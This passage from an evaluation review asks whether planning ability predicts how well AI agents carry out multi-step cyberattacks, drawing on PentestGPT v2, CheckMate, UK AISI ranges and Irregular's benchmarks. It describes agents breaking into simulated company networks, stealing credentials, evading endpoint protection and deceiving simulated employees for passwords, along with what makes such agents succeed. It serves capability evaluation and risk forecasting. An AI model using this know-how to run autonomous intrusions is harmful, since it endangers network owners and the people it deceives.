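In one case from the paper that illustrates the inconsistency, CheckMate broke into an old version of a messaging program in three steps, while Claude Code took 26. Claude Code abandoned its first scans because it lacked the necessary permission, and wrote substitutes when it could have obtained that permission. Later it kept switching between half-finished lines of attack. These are failures to replan sensibly, though better knowledge of the tools would have prevented the first one.

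The 20% is hard to interpret mainly because the comparison changes the tools as well as the planner. CheckMate came with ready-made actions for specialised security tools, which Claude Code tended to neglect in favour of its own scripts. The researchers also tested two other versions of Claude Code, one with searchable information on more than 14,000 tool modules and one that kept a structured planning file. On 20 tasks with three attempts each, CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest. But all the versions gained access at least once, and the researchers compared them only on cost and time. The evidence that planning saved time and money is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised the success rate.

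Vulhub targets also rarely require long plans, because each is a single vulnerable application and the agent rarely has anything further to attack after breaking in. CheckMate's results therefore don't show how much the planner would help with the move from B to C.

### Two kinds of failure

Deng and colleagues also studied longer attacks. They describe analyzing 28 systems, but only 10 met their criteria, and they tested five. Most of the excluded systems either did not exploit weaknesses or were commercial products without published details.

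The evaluation used three tests. The first has 104 web challenges, most of which take one to three steps. The second has 13 practice machines that the agent must take over completely. The third, GOAD, is a simulated company network of five machines, where a successful attack takes five to ten linked steps.

Two researchers independently read the records of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each system, and sorted the causes into two types. In a capability gap (Type A), the agent describes the right approach but can't carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool or gets a command wrong. In a complexity barrier (Type B), the agent has shown it can use the tools it needs but still loses track of how to proceed.

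| Cause of failure | Type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | Capability gap | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | Complexity barrier | 18% |
| Committing too early to one route | Complexity barrier | 16% |
| Exploring too long without attacking | Complexity barrier | 12% |
| Failing to join completed steps into an attack | Complexity barrier | 12% |

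Deng and colleagues trace all the complexity barriers to misjudged difficulty. An agent that can't tell whether a route will take 3 steps or 30 may stay on it far too long, or keep exploring and never attack. This explains early commitment and endless exploring well, but it explains forgetting less well, because an agent can judge a route correctly and still lose the password it found an hour earlier. Deng and colleagues reply that such an agent failed to notice how full its working memory was, but that stretches the meaning of "difficulty".

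Only two of these causes, committing too early and exploring too long, are clearly failures of planning, and together they account for 28% of the failures. Counting failures to join steps as well brings the total to 40%, although some of those also came from lost information. The 58% figure for complexity barriers therefore overstates how often planning was the problem.

The evidence that better tools fix capability gaps is also mixed. According to Deng and colleagues, improved tools resolve 68% of failures on the web challenges but only 21% on the company network. Their experiments show a smaller effect on the web challenges. Giving PentestGPT, an older system, the missing tool documentation raised its success rate from 27% to 38%, which removed about 15% of its failures. A fuller set of tools and reference material raised a GPT-5.2 agent's success rate from 54% to 68%, which removed about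 30%. The same tools made no difference on the company network, which fits the theory.

### What difficulty-aware planning added

PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues built in response, estimates how hard each open route is based on how many steps probably remain, how strong the evidence is, how often the route has already failed and how full the model's working memory is. The estimate determines whether the system explores further, attacks or abandons the route.

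The table compares PentestGPT v2 with the best result from four older systems. All the models had extended reasoning switched on.

| Test | System | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web challenges solved | Best older system | 61% | 60% | 54% |
| | PentestGPT v2 | 85% | 91% | 79% |
| Practice machines taken over, of 13 | Best older system | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| | PentestGPT v2 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
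| Network machines taken over, of 5 | Best older system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | PentestGPT v2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

PentestGPT v2 scored highest with every model, leading by 24 to 31 percentage points on the web challenges. Its 91% score is the best of three trials, but the average was 89%, compared with 59% for the best older system.

These gains reflect the whole system, which also has new tools and a separate memory, while the older systems kept their own tools. To separate the effects of the components, Deng and colleagues started with a plain GPT-5.2 agent with a command line and added one component at a time.

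| Agent | Web challenges | Practice machines | Network machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command line | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Tools and reference material added | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Difficulty-aware planning added | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

Planning contributed 9 of the 31 points gained on the web challenges, two of the four extra practice machines and one of the two extra network machines. It therefore accounted for a larger share of the gains in the longer attacks, as expected. This is better evidence than the CheckMate comparison because the planner was added after the tools, which then stayed the same.

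This evidence is still limited. Results on the practice machines varied by about one machine between trials, so a gain of two is suggestive at best, and the network result rests on one extra machine in a single network. The order in which the components were added also matters, because a planner might add more or less to an agent without good tools. The published breakdown covers only GPT-5.2, so the contribution of planning to the gains with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is unknown.

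The agents' behaviour on the practice machines gives some independent support for this explanation. PentestGPT followed a route for an average of 12.4 steps before trying another, while PentestGPT v2 switched after 5.1. It also explored more than twice as many routes and made 2.6 successful changes of route per machine, up from 0.4. These figures directly measure how the agents revise a plan after failure, and they changed in the direction the explanation predicts.

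On one hard machine, the older system failed 47 times to crack a password and never changed its approach. Better planning led PentestGPT v2 to give up on cracking and look for a way around the login. To find one, it also needed its reference material, which supplied a fact about how the website compared passwords.

Giving up early can also be a mistake. The only practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to compromise used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The system found the relevant service, failed three times and abandoned it. Repeated failure looks the same whether a route is hopeless or just needs a new idea, so a planner that relies on past failures will tend to avoid attacks that need one.

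PentestGPT v2 also entered a live hacking competition with 13 newly released machines. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it completed 10 of them, including all eight rated easy or medium. It completed neither of the two in the hardest category. No public solutions existed yet, so the model could not have remembered them. But there was no version without the planner to compare it with.

### Planning among other improvements

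*From Capabilities to Performance*, an older study by a different team, isolated planning more directly by testing five additions, one at a time, on three agents built on GPT-4. One addition, adaptive planning, lets an agent reorder its goals and change course after a failure. The other four share memory across the whole attack, pass information between the agent's parts, block unnecessary tool use, and monitor the network in real time. The table gives the share of subtasks completed without any addition and the gain from each addition in percentage points.

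| Agent | No addition | Planning | Memory | Messaging | Tool control | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +27.1 | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +11.0 | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +20.3 | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +5.0 |

Adding planning helped all three agents. It helped two of them more than any other addition did, but ranked fourth for PentestGPT. The researchers rated PenHeal's planning higher than PentestGPT's before any addition, yet PenHeal gained nearly twice as much. PentestGPT's smaller gain is therefore hard to explain by saying that it already planned well, even though it keeps a tree of tasks.

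Plain GPT-4, without these additions or the specialised scaffolds, completed 72.7% of the subtasks, slightly more than the best agent with one addition. The additions may therefore have mostly made up for performance lost to the scaffolds. However, people intervened 23 times for plain GPT-4 and only five times for PenHeal in its basic form, which complicates the comparison.

Deng and colleagues may have found the same problem with newer models. Their plain GPT-5.2 agent solved 54% of the web challenges, about the same as PentestGPT with its task tree (53%) and more than AutoPT, which moves through a fixed set of attack phases (50%). An external planning structure can evidently fail to help, even when a strong model carries out the steps.

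*Hackers or Hallucinators?* compared more designs under the same conditions, running 13 attack systems and two ordinary coding agents twice each on 22 web challenges, all using the DeepSeek v3.2 model. Harder challenges were worth more points, and the maximum total was 130. Two systems that organise their plans as graphs scored 83 and 27. PentestGPT, which uses a tree, scored 18. The highest score, 88, went to a system that uses a simple linear plan and sends several agents down different routes at once. The two coding agents, which had only simple instructions and general tools, scored 72 and 69, outscoring nine of the 13 specialised systems.

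The form of the plan doesn't decide the result. This comparison can't isolate the effect of planning, because the systems also differ in memory, tools and the number of agents. But the researchers read the records of the runs and found several ways an added planner's work can be wasted. In one system, the planner proposed two routes and the main agent usually took the one ranked first. Another had three planners, whose advice sometimes conflicted. In a third, an adviser wrote four steps at a time, but the agent used only the next one, and the unused advice accumulated in the agent's working memory.

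The study also found that adding knowledge, the recommended fix for capability gaps, can make agents perform worse. Removing the reference material from six systems improved three of them considerably, and the graph-based system's score rose from 83 to 90. Retrieved information that didn't match the target had misdirected the agents. Added knowledge can therefore cause planning failures, which analysts will miss if they treat capability gaps and planning failures as separate problems.

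Both kinds of failure remained common. On a challenge that required the agent to combine several weaknesses, only one run in six completed the whole chain. On another, built around a published weakness, agents identified the weakness correctly but failed to write a working exploit in 57% of runs, a failure that a better plan would not have prevented.

### Why a useful planner does not make planning scores predictive

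Deng and colleagues' breakdown supports the causal claim, at least for GPT-5.2, because they added the planner without changing the model or tools. But the prediction claim is about differences between models, and a planner can help every model without explaining those differences.

Suppose two models attack the network of three machines, and each picks the right order half the time. The first succeeds at each break-in nine times in ten, so it reaches C in about 40% of attempts. The second succeeds at each break-in only half the time and reaches C in about 12%. A planner that always supplies the right order doubles both figures, to 81% and 25%. Planning matters here, but the two models have identical planning scores, so nobody could tell from those scores which model is more dangerous.

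If Deng and colleagues are right that misjudged difficulty is largely the same in every model, the real situation resembles this example.

The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, creates a further problem. Plain GPT-4 and the three agents built on it would all get the same score on a planning test of the model, yet their completion rates ranged from 26% to 73%. CheckMate reports an even sharper contrast with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which broke into most targets in Claude Code but never confirmed a weakness in OpenInterpreter, another general-purpose agent. Claude Code running OpenAI's o4-mini did no better. A planning score for the model alone can't predict results that depend this much on the scaffold, unless evaluators hold the scaffold constant.

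*From Capabilities to Performance* rates how well each agent planned, which allows a rough check of whether planning predicts performance. PenHeal received the highest rating but came third of six in subtasks completed, behind plain GPT-4 and Claude, which both had moderate ratings. The two agents with low ratings had the two lowest completion rates. Six agents, four of them using the same model, are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the ratings were judgements of whole agents, not scores on a planning test. But the pattern fits the idea that a planning score might identify weak attackers better than it ranks strong ones.

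A more informative experiment would connect the two claims by giving a range of models a planning test, then having each model attack the same networks with and without the same external planner. If planning scores predict success because they measure planning, the weakest planners should gain the most from the external planner, and the scores should predict success less well once every model has it. If the scores predict success just as well with the planner in place, they are probably measuring general capability.

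Deng and colleagues didn't test the models' planning separately, so their results fall far short of this. PentestGPT v2 also didn't narrow the gap between models. With extended reasoning, the best of the three models scored 12 points higher than the worst on the web challenges, compared with a gap of 7 points in the strongest older system. This may be because PentestGPT v2 still relies on the model to judge each route, so a model with better judgement benefits more.

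How well a model judges the number of steps remaining in an attack might be a more specific predictor than a puzzle score. In a pilot study on 50 attack records, GPT-4o's estimates were off by about four steps on average, but they ranked the routes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between estimated and actual length. Evaluators could measure this from old records without letting a model attack anything. The figure is for GPT-4o alone, so it doesn't show whether models that judge distance better also break into more systems.

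### Whether newer models still gain

Deng and colleagues conclude that difficulty-aware planning has value "that model improvements cannot replicate". Their best evidence comes from extended reasoning, which improves a model's performance without changing the system around it. On the web challenges, reasoning added 6 to 9 points to the older systems, about as much as the external planner added to the GPT-5.2 agent. PentestGPT v2 still led the best older system by 24 to 31 points with reasoning, compared with 24 to 30 points without it.

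That shows only that reasoning didn't replace the whole package of tools, planning and memory. It is unclear whether reasoning reduced the need for the planner in particular, because the step-by-step breakdown covers GPT-5.2 only with reasoning on.

Other results in the paper suggest that stronger models do overcome some complexity barriers. On the company network, the four older general-purpose systems took over no machines with GPT-4o and one each with GPT-5, although their designs had not changed. The paper also reports that difficulty assessment cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27% while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. These rates can't both be shares of the remaining failures, because those would have to add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of the original number of failures. Neither set of figures separates the failures by model, which the claim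 about model improvements would require. The evidence fits the abstract's wording, "does not eliminate", better than "cannot replicate".

The paper also claims that the older designs matter less as models improve, because they mostly compensate for weaknesses that better models no longer have. On the web challenges, the gap between the best and worst of the five older systems shrank from 12 points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5. On the practice machines, the paper reports that the gap shrank from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, a system specialised for company networks. Cochise stayed at four machines while the others reached seven or eight, so with it included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

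The newest models in the CheckMate and PentestGPT v2 experiments date from late 2025, so the results don't show how much a planner would help the models of autumn 2026. On short web challenges, a planner probably can't raise the success rate much. PentestGPT v2 already solved 91% of them with Opus 4.5, and if a newer model came close to that by itself, a planner could improve little except time and cost, both of which CheckMate cut by half.

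Longer attacks leave more room for improvement. PentestGPT v2 never took over the fifth machine in the company network. It identified the required attack but reached its token limit before it could carry it out. A newer model might succeed because it plans more efficiently, or only because it has a higher token limit. Telling these explanations apart would require running the newer model with and without the planner.

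## Whole attacks on simulated networks: the UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The longest attacks in the PentestGPT v2 experiments took five to ten linked steps. The main range at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) requires 32, so choosing and ordering steps should matter more there. But ranges usually measure how far the agent got, which doesn't show why it stopped.

AISI built its own ranges because public CTF challenges had become inadequate for testing advanced models. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticises such challenges as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring.

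### Two ranges and seven models

The larger range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent's goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and work out how a program functions without its source code (reverse engineering). The 32 steps form nine milestones.

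The agent uses a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting, with a standard set of security tools. When a run gets too long for the model's context window, the scaffold summarizes the earlier part. This allows runs of up to 100 million tokens, but even an agent that plans well can't use a password that the summary left out.

The smaller range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. The best single run at any token budget completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

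The number of steps completed overstates how much of the attack a model has done. The best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The other ten steps would therefore take about 8 hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each of the 22.

Each generation of models got further than the one before on the same token budget. Models became much better at planning puzzles over the same period, so planning scores would almost certainly correlate with these results. But the correlation would not support the added-value claim, because models improved at nearly everything else too.

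### Progress from a larger token budget

For a given model, progress through The Last Ones rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget:

steps ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(tokens),

where *a* and *b* differ between models. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The largest gain was probably Opus 4.6's, since 59% more than 9.8 steps is 15.6, and AISI later gave this model's average at 100 million tokens as 16. That makes *b* about 6 for Opus 4.6, so each doubling of the budget adds a little under two steps. If the line continued, the model would need about a billion tokens to average 22 steps.

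An attacker needs only money, not technical skill, to take advantage of this. How the extra tokens help the agent is less clear. They allow longer reasoning, more attempts at a failed step and more exploration, without changing the trained model. Longer reasoning could improve the agent's plan, but retrying a step doesn't necessarily do so. Larger budgets also help outside security. UK AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks and 22% on mathematical and academic ones.

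Range results are harder to predict from a planning score because they depend on the budget. A model that takes a puzzle test once, under fixed conditions, has one planning score, but Opus 4.6's average on the range differs by about six steps between the two budgets. Researchers would have to compare models at the same budget, and their choice of budget could affect the ranking, because recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

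The gains may not continue indefinitely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every release period it examined. A logarithmic trend already has diminishing returns, so the two findings differ only on the plateau, which for The Last Ones might lie beyond 100 million tokens. The paper also reports that larger models gain more from each token on harder and longer tasks. If so, giving a weak model a huge token budget is a poor substitute for using a strong model in a long attack.

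### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

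OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI later reported 3 in 10. A chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows both GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview reaching about 22 steps with 100 million tokens.

Ten attempts are too few to rank such similar models. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Even the improvement from three successes to six between the Mythos Preview checkpoints could easily be due to chance, although the first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

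Better execution might explain these successes without any improvement in planning. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also led on AISI's expert-level single tasks, scoring 71.4% and 68.6% against GPT-5.4's 52.4%. Models that exploit individual weaknesses more often should complete more chains even if they order the steps no better. Planning could also have improved, but these scores don't separate its effect from that of execution.

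In its accounts of the two models, AISI says little about why attempts failed. It is clearest about the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which it says got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, meaning the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial equipment. AISI therefore cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. It does not attribute the failure to planning, missing knowledge or execution. In its later update, it says only that each range "requires sustained planning and execution capability".

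Any of the three could stop a run. Irregular, for instance, finds that models often handle single tasks well but fail when they have to sequence them or repair their own errors. Some runs may also have ended only because they reached the token limit, since Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

AISI could learn more by telling a stalled agent which step comes next, without explaining how to do it. If the agent then completed the step, its problem was probably choosing what to do. If it failed again, AISI could supply the missing technical fact, and a further failure would suggest a problem with execution. This would resemble the PentestEval experiment that replaced GPT-4o's early decisions with experts' answers, but on a much longer attack.

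### How small errors accumulate over 32 steps

Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose an agent always knows which step comes next, and each attempt at a step succeeds independently with probability *p*. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*³². If it can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so the chance rises to (1 − (1 − *p*)²)³².

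| Success rate per try | Completes the attack, no retries | Average steps completed, no retries | Completes the attack, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 99% |

All of these agents plan perfectly, so they would get the same score on a good planning test. But without retries, the most reliable agent completes the attack about fifteen times as often as the least reliable. Allowing one retry per step raises the least reliable agent's completion rate by even more.

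On this simple model, the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 correspond to a success rate of 96.3% per step, and the newer checkpoint's 6 in 10 to 98.4%. A gain of two percentage points in reliability would therefore double the completion rate, and a small improvement in planning could have the same effect. An agent that executes every step perfectly but chooses a fatal wrong step one time in twenty would complete the attack only 19% of the time, the same rate as an agent that chooses perfectly but fails one step in twenty. The completion rate alone can't distinguish the two.

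Some recovery from errors, such as rerunning a command after a temporary fault, requires almost no planning, but recognising that a route is hopeless and choosing another is part of planning ability. The value of a retry also depends on the defenders. AISI's original ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent can fail repeatedly and lose only tokens. If each failed try carried a 10% chance that a defender would end the attack, the agent in the first row would complete it 54% of the time instead of 72%.

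The assumption that steps are independent and equally hard is unrealistic. The human time estimates suggest that the later steps are much harder, and one very hard step can matter more than the average success rate across steps. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time on 31 steps but only 10% of the time on the remaining one will complete the attack about 9% of the time. With the same average success rate, 96.7%, on every step, it would complete the attack 34% of the time.

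AISI's results fit this pattern, though only weakly. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22. If all the steps were equally hard, about 21% of Opus 4.6's runs and 46% of Mythos Preview's would have finished, but the actual figures were 0% and 30%. Both shortfalls are what we would expect if the hardest steps came late, but with only ten runs per model, either could be chance.

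Steps also depend on what the agent found earlier. A password found in step 5 might make step 20 easy, and an agent that missed it might be unable to complete step 20 at all. Retries are not independent either. If the second try always had the same result as the first, retrying would not help, and the 72% in the table would fall back to 3%.

Finally, multiplying the probabilities assumes there is only one route. That suits AISI's older ranges, whose builders arranged the weaknesses in sequential attack chains. A real network may offer several routes, or none, and an agent that fails on one may still succeed on another. Planning matters more there than in a fixed chain, because the agent has to find and compare routes.

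### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no fixed chain. It tests whether a model can discover and exploit a route through a company network where nobody deliberately planted one (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The agent had no assurance that a route existed, whereas The Last Ones has a known solution.

The range took five months to design, build and secure. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. That review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

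The simulated company carries out sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have a separate Microsoft Active Directory installation. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and endpoint protection software watches individual machines for malicious activity. The agent started with network access but no login details. It had to gain control of the research systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond that objective.

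| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but that was its fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

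AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It knew the network in detail and had tested many earlier models, but still greatly underestimated the new ones. A better predictor would be useful, though this failure doesn't show that a planning score would have been more accurate.

The Astra models also did things AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Some of this is planning, since the agent has to decide which experiment to run and what to do after the result. But the models also had to invent techniques, which planning puzzles don't test, and they drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Zero Energy therefore shows that the models can combine these abilities,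 but not how much planning contributed.

### What the Zero Energy result depends on

The most important caveat is that an error in the range's router let an agent make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details. AISI's review of the range had missed the error.

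In the network of three machines, this would be like letting A connect directly to C. The agent would still have to break into C but would no longer have to work out that B comes first. The error removed part of the attack where ordering steps matters most, so Zero Energy is weaker evidence about planning than its builders intended. The error probably doesn't explain why the models' results differed, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same faulty router and still failed.

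Other conditions also made the test easier or harder than a real attack. The table lists their probable effects, which AISI did not measure separately.

| Condition | Probable effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than with the public versions |
| No human or AI security team responded to alerts | Easier |
| Some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, were off because they worked poorly in the simulation | Easier |
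| The systems had only patches from before September 2026 | Easier, if later patches fixed weaknesses the models used |
| The network was small and the goal narrow | Easier |
| The network had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear, because there was less to search but also less to attack |
| The agents had no internet access | Harder, because they couldn't look anything up |
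| No human guided the agents, and a better scaffold or larger budget might have helped | Harder |

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about what the models could do on this range with more help, but it doesn't mean they would do at least as well against a defended company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

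Some of the coverage is misleading. AISI described The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network, but Mathur applies that description to Zero Energy. AISI's report on Zero Energy covers only three models, all from OpenAI, so it doesn't directly compare them with Claude Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine may be right that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but it wrongly presents this as a finding of the report.

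It is also unclear how far the result extends to other hardened systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may have used "hardened" for different levels of protection. The difference matters because a model meets one of the two conditions for the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing that condition, though its single result again combines planning and execution.

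### Comparing Zero Energy with a planning puzzle

Cheng and Ling's sliding-tile test also covered two of the three models, which allows a very small comparison between planning and hacking. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, as the correlation claim predicts. But the models come from the same developer, and Astra's greater general capability could explain both results.

The puzzle scores would also have poorly predicted the size of the difference. Sol solved 64% of the longer boards but never solved Zero Energy. Many small errors adding up or the lack of one essential technique could explain this gap.

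Success rate can't distinguish the two Astra models, as with the best models on the sliding-tile boards, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra took about 36% as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 39% as much. It may have wasted fewer actions, which would make the savings similar to a better economy score in the puzzles, but faster computers or lower prices per token could also have contributed.

AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy, which could be a fairer trial of planning as a predictor. If sliding-tile scores predict this kind of hacking, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 should solve the range, as GPT-6 Astra did, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 should fail, as Sol did. Testing whether planning scores improve on a forecast from general capability would also require recording that forecast before the runs begin.

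The institute also intends to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to start some runs outside the network and others inside. Comparing the two would show how much harder the attack becomes when the agent has to break in first. If strong planners had a larger advantage in the runs that start outside, that would be better evidence that planning matters than the present results, unless breaking in also required another skill that only those models had.

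## Single skills against whole operations: Irregular's tests and exploit benchmarks

Results from a cyber range show how far an agent got, but rarely whether poor planning stopped it. Irregular tests models both on isolated attack skills and on whole operations that combine them. A model that has the separate skills but can't complete an operation may be failing to plan, so the gap between its two scores could roughly measure its planning ability. This works only if the two tests differ in little besides how much planning they require.

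### Atomic Tasks and CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the company's Atomic Tasks as self-contained, expert-written challenges that each test one basic skill, such as analysing a network protocol. Irregular keeps them private to limit memorisation. On the hardest tasks, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Irregular attributes the improvement to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds.

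The name "atomic" is slightly misleading, because some of the hardest tasks require a model to chain several weaknesses. A single-skill score therefore partly reflects planning ability.

CyScenarioBench has task-level tests that cover one action, path-level tests that cover a sequence along one branch of an attack, and campaign-level tests that cover a whole attack with several possible routes. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds every network from scratch. Monitoring tools react to the attacker. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model may have to deceive, or recorded meetings in which someone mentions login details.

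In late 2025, Irregular reported that models in such settings were bad at keeping to a strategy over thousands of actions, remembering the state of the network, and changing course after a failure. The first and third are part of planning ability as defined here, while the second is memory. The models often wrote correct commands but couldn't work out what to test next or where to go when a route was blocked.

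### What the paired scores show

Irregular has tested several models on both suites. Its *Model Evaluation* covers OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Irregular's results for Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection.

| Model | Single skills (Atomic Tasks) | Whole operations (CyScenarioBench) |
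|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% on network security, 72% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, 53% on evasion | None completed |
| GLM-5.2 | Solved three tasks that required several steps | None completed |
| Beam | 43% to 60%, depending on the category | None completed |

All three models scored zero on whole operations, so these results can't show whether models with better single skills complete more of them. They do show a gap between single skills and whole operations, but that gap could exist without any weakness in planning. If an operation takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time, it will finish 0.6% of its attempts. That rises to about 4% if it succeeds at each step 72% of the time, and about 22% at 86%. Beam's results are roughly what an agent with perfect planning and Beam's single skills would achieve.

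Retries or easier steps would raise these figures, and a typical scenario step may well be easier than an expert-level Atomic Task. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a planning problem, but it shows that a score of zero is weak evidence of one.

Some scenarios also require skills that the Atomic Tasks don't seem to cover, such as persuading an employee to give up a password. The published task categories are network security, finding and exploiting weaknesses, and evasion. A model that plans well could still fail such a scenario if it is bad at persuasion.

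The levels of CyScenarioBench suggest a cleaner measure. An evaluator could test each step of a path separately, multiply the success rates, and compare the result with how often the model completes the path:

chaining ratio = *P*(path) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ).

If a model succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time, and chaining them adds no difficulty, it would complete all five 33% of the time. If it completed them only 10% of the time, the ratio of actual to expected success would be about 0.3, and its performance on the single skills could not explain the shortfall. Either poor planning or poor memory could. Irregular says it measures how performance degrades over longer interactions, but it publishes only aggregate findings.

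Irregular's description of how GPT-5.3-Codex failed is more direct evidence. The model often found a plausible way in, then lost track of what it was doing in later stages or didn't adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong. The second is a failure to replan. But Irregular doesn't report how many runs failed this way, so the description can't be compared with Deng and colleagues' breakdown of 200 failures.

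Irregular judged GLM-5.2's technical depth on bounded tasks to be comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three did better than GLM-5.2 on the scenarios. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. A difference in planning ability could explain why models with similar single skills performed differently on whole operations. Irregular attributes GLM-5.2's lower performance to weak "sustained execution across long, dependent attack chains", a phrase that covers both planning and carrying out the steps.

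Reliability could also explain the difference. Irregular found GLM-5.2 less reliable than the other three, and even small differences in reliability matter a great deal in long attacks.

GLM-5.2 also solved nothing on FrontierCyber, a third suite, which tests open-ended research on real targets. It inspected the source code and built its own tools but never reached a result. This could mean that the model struggles with all long tasks, including those that don't require moving through a network, or the targets may have been too hard for it.

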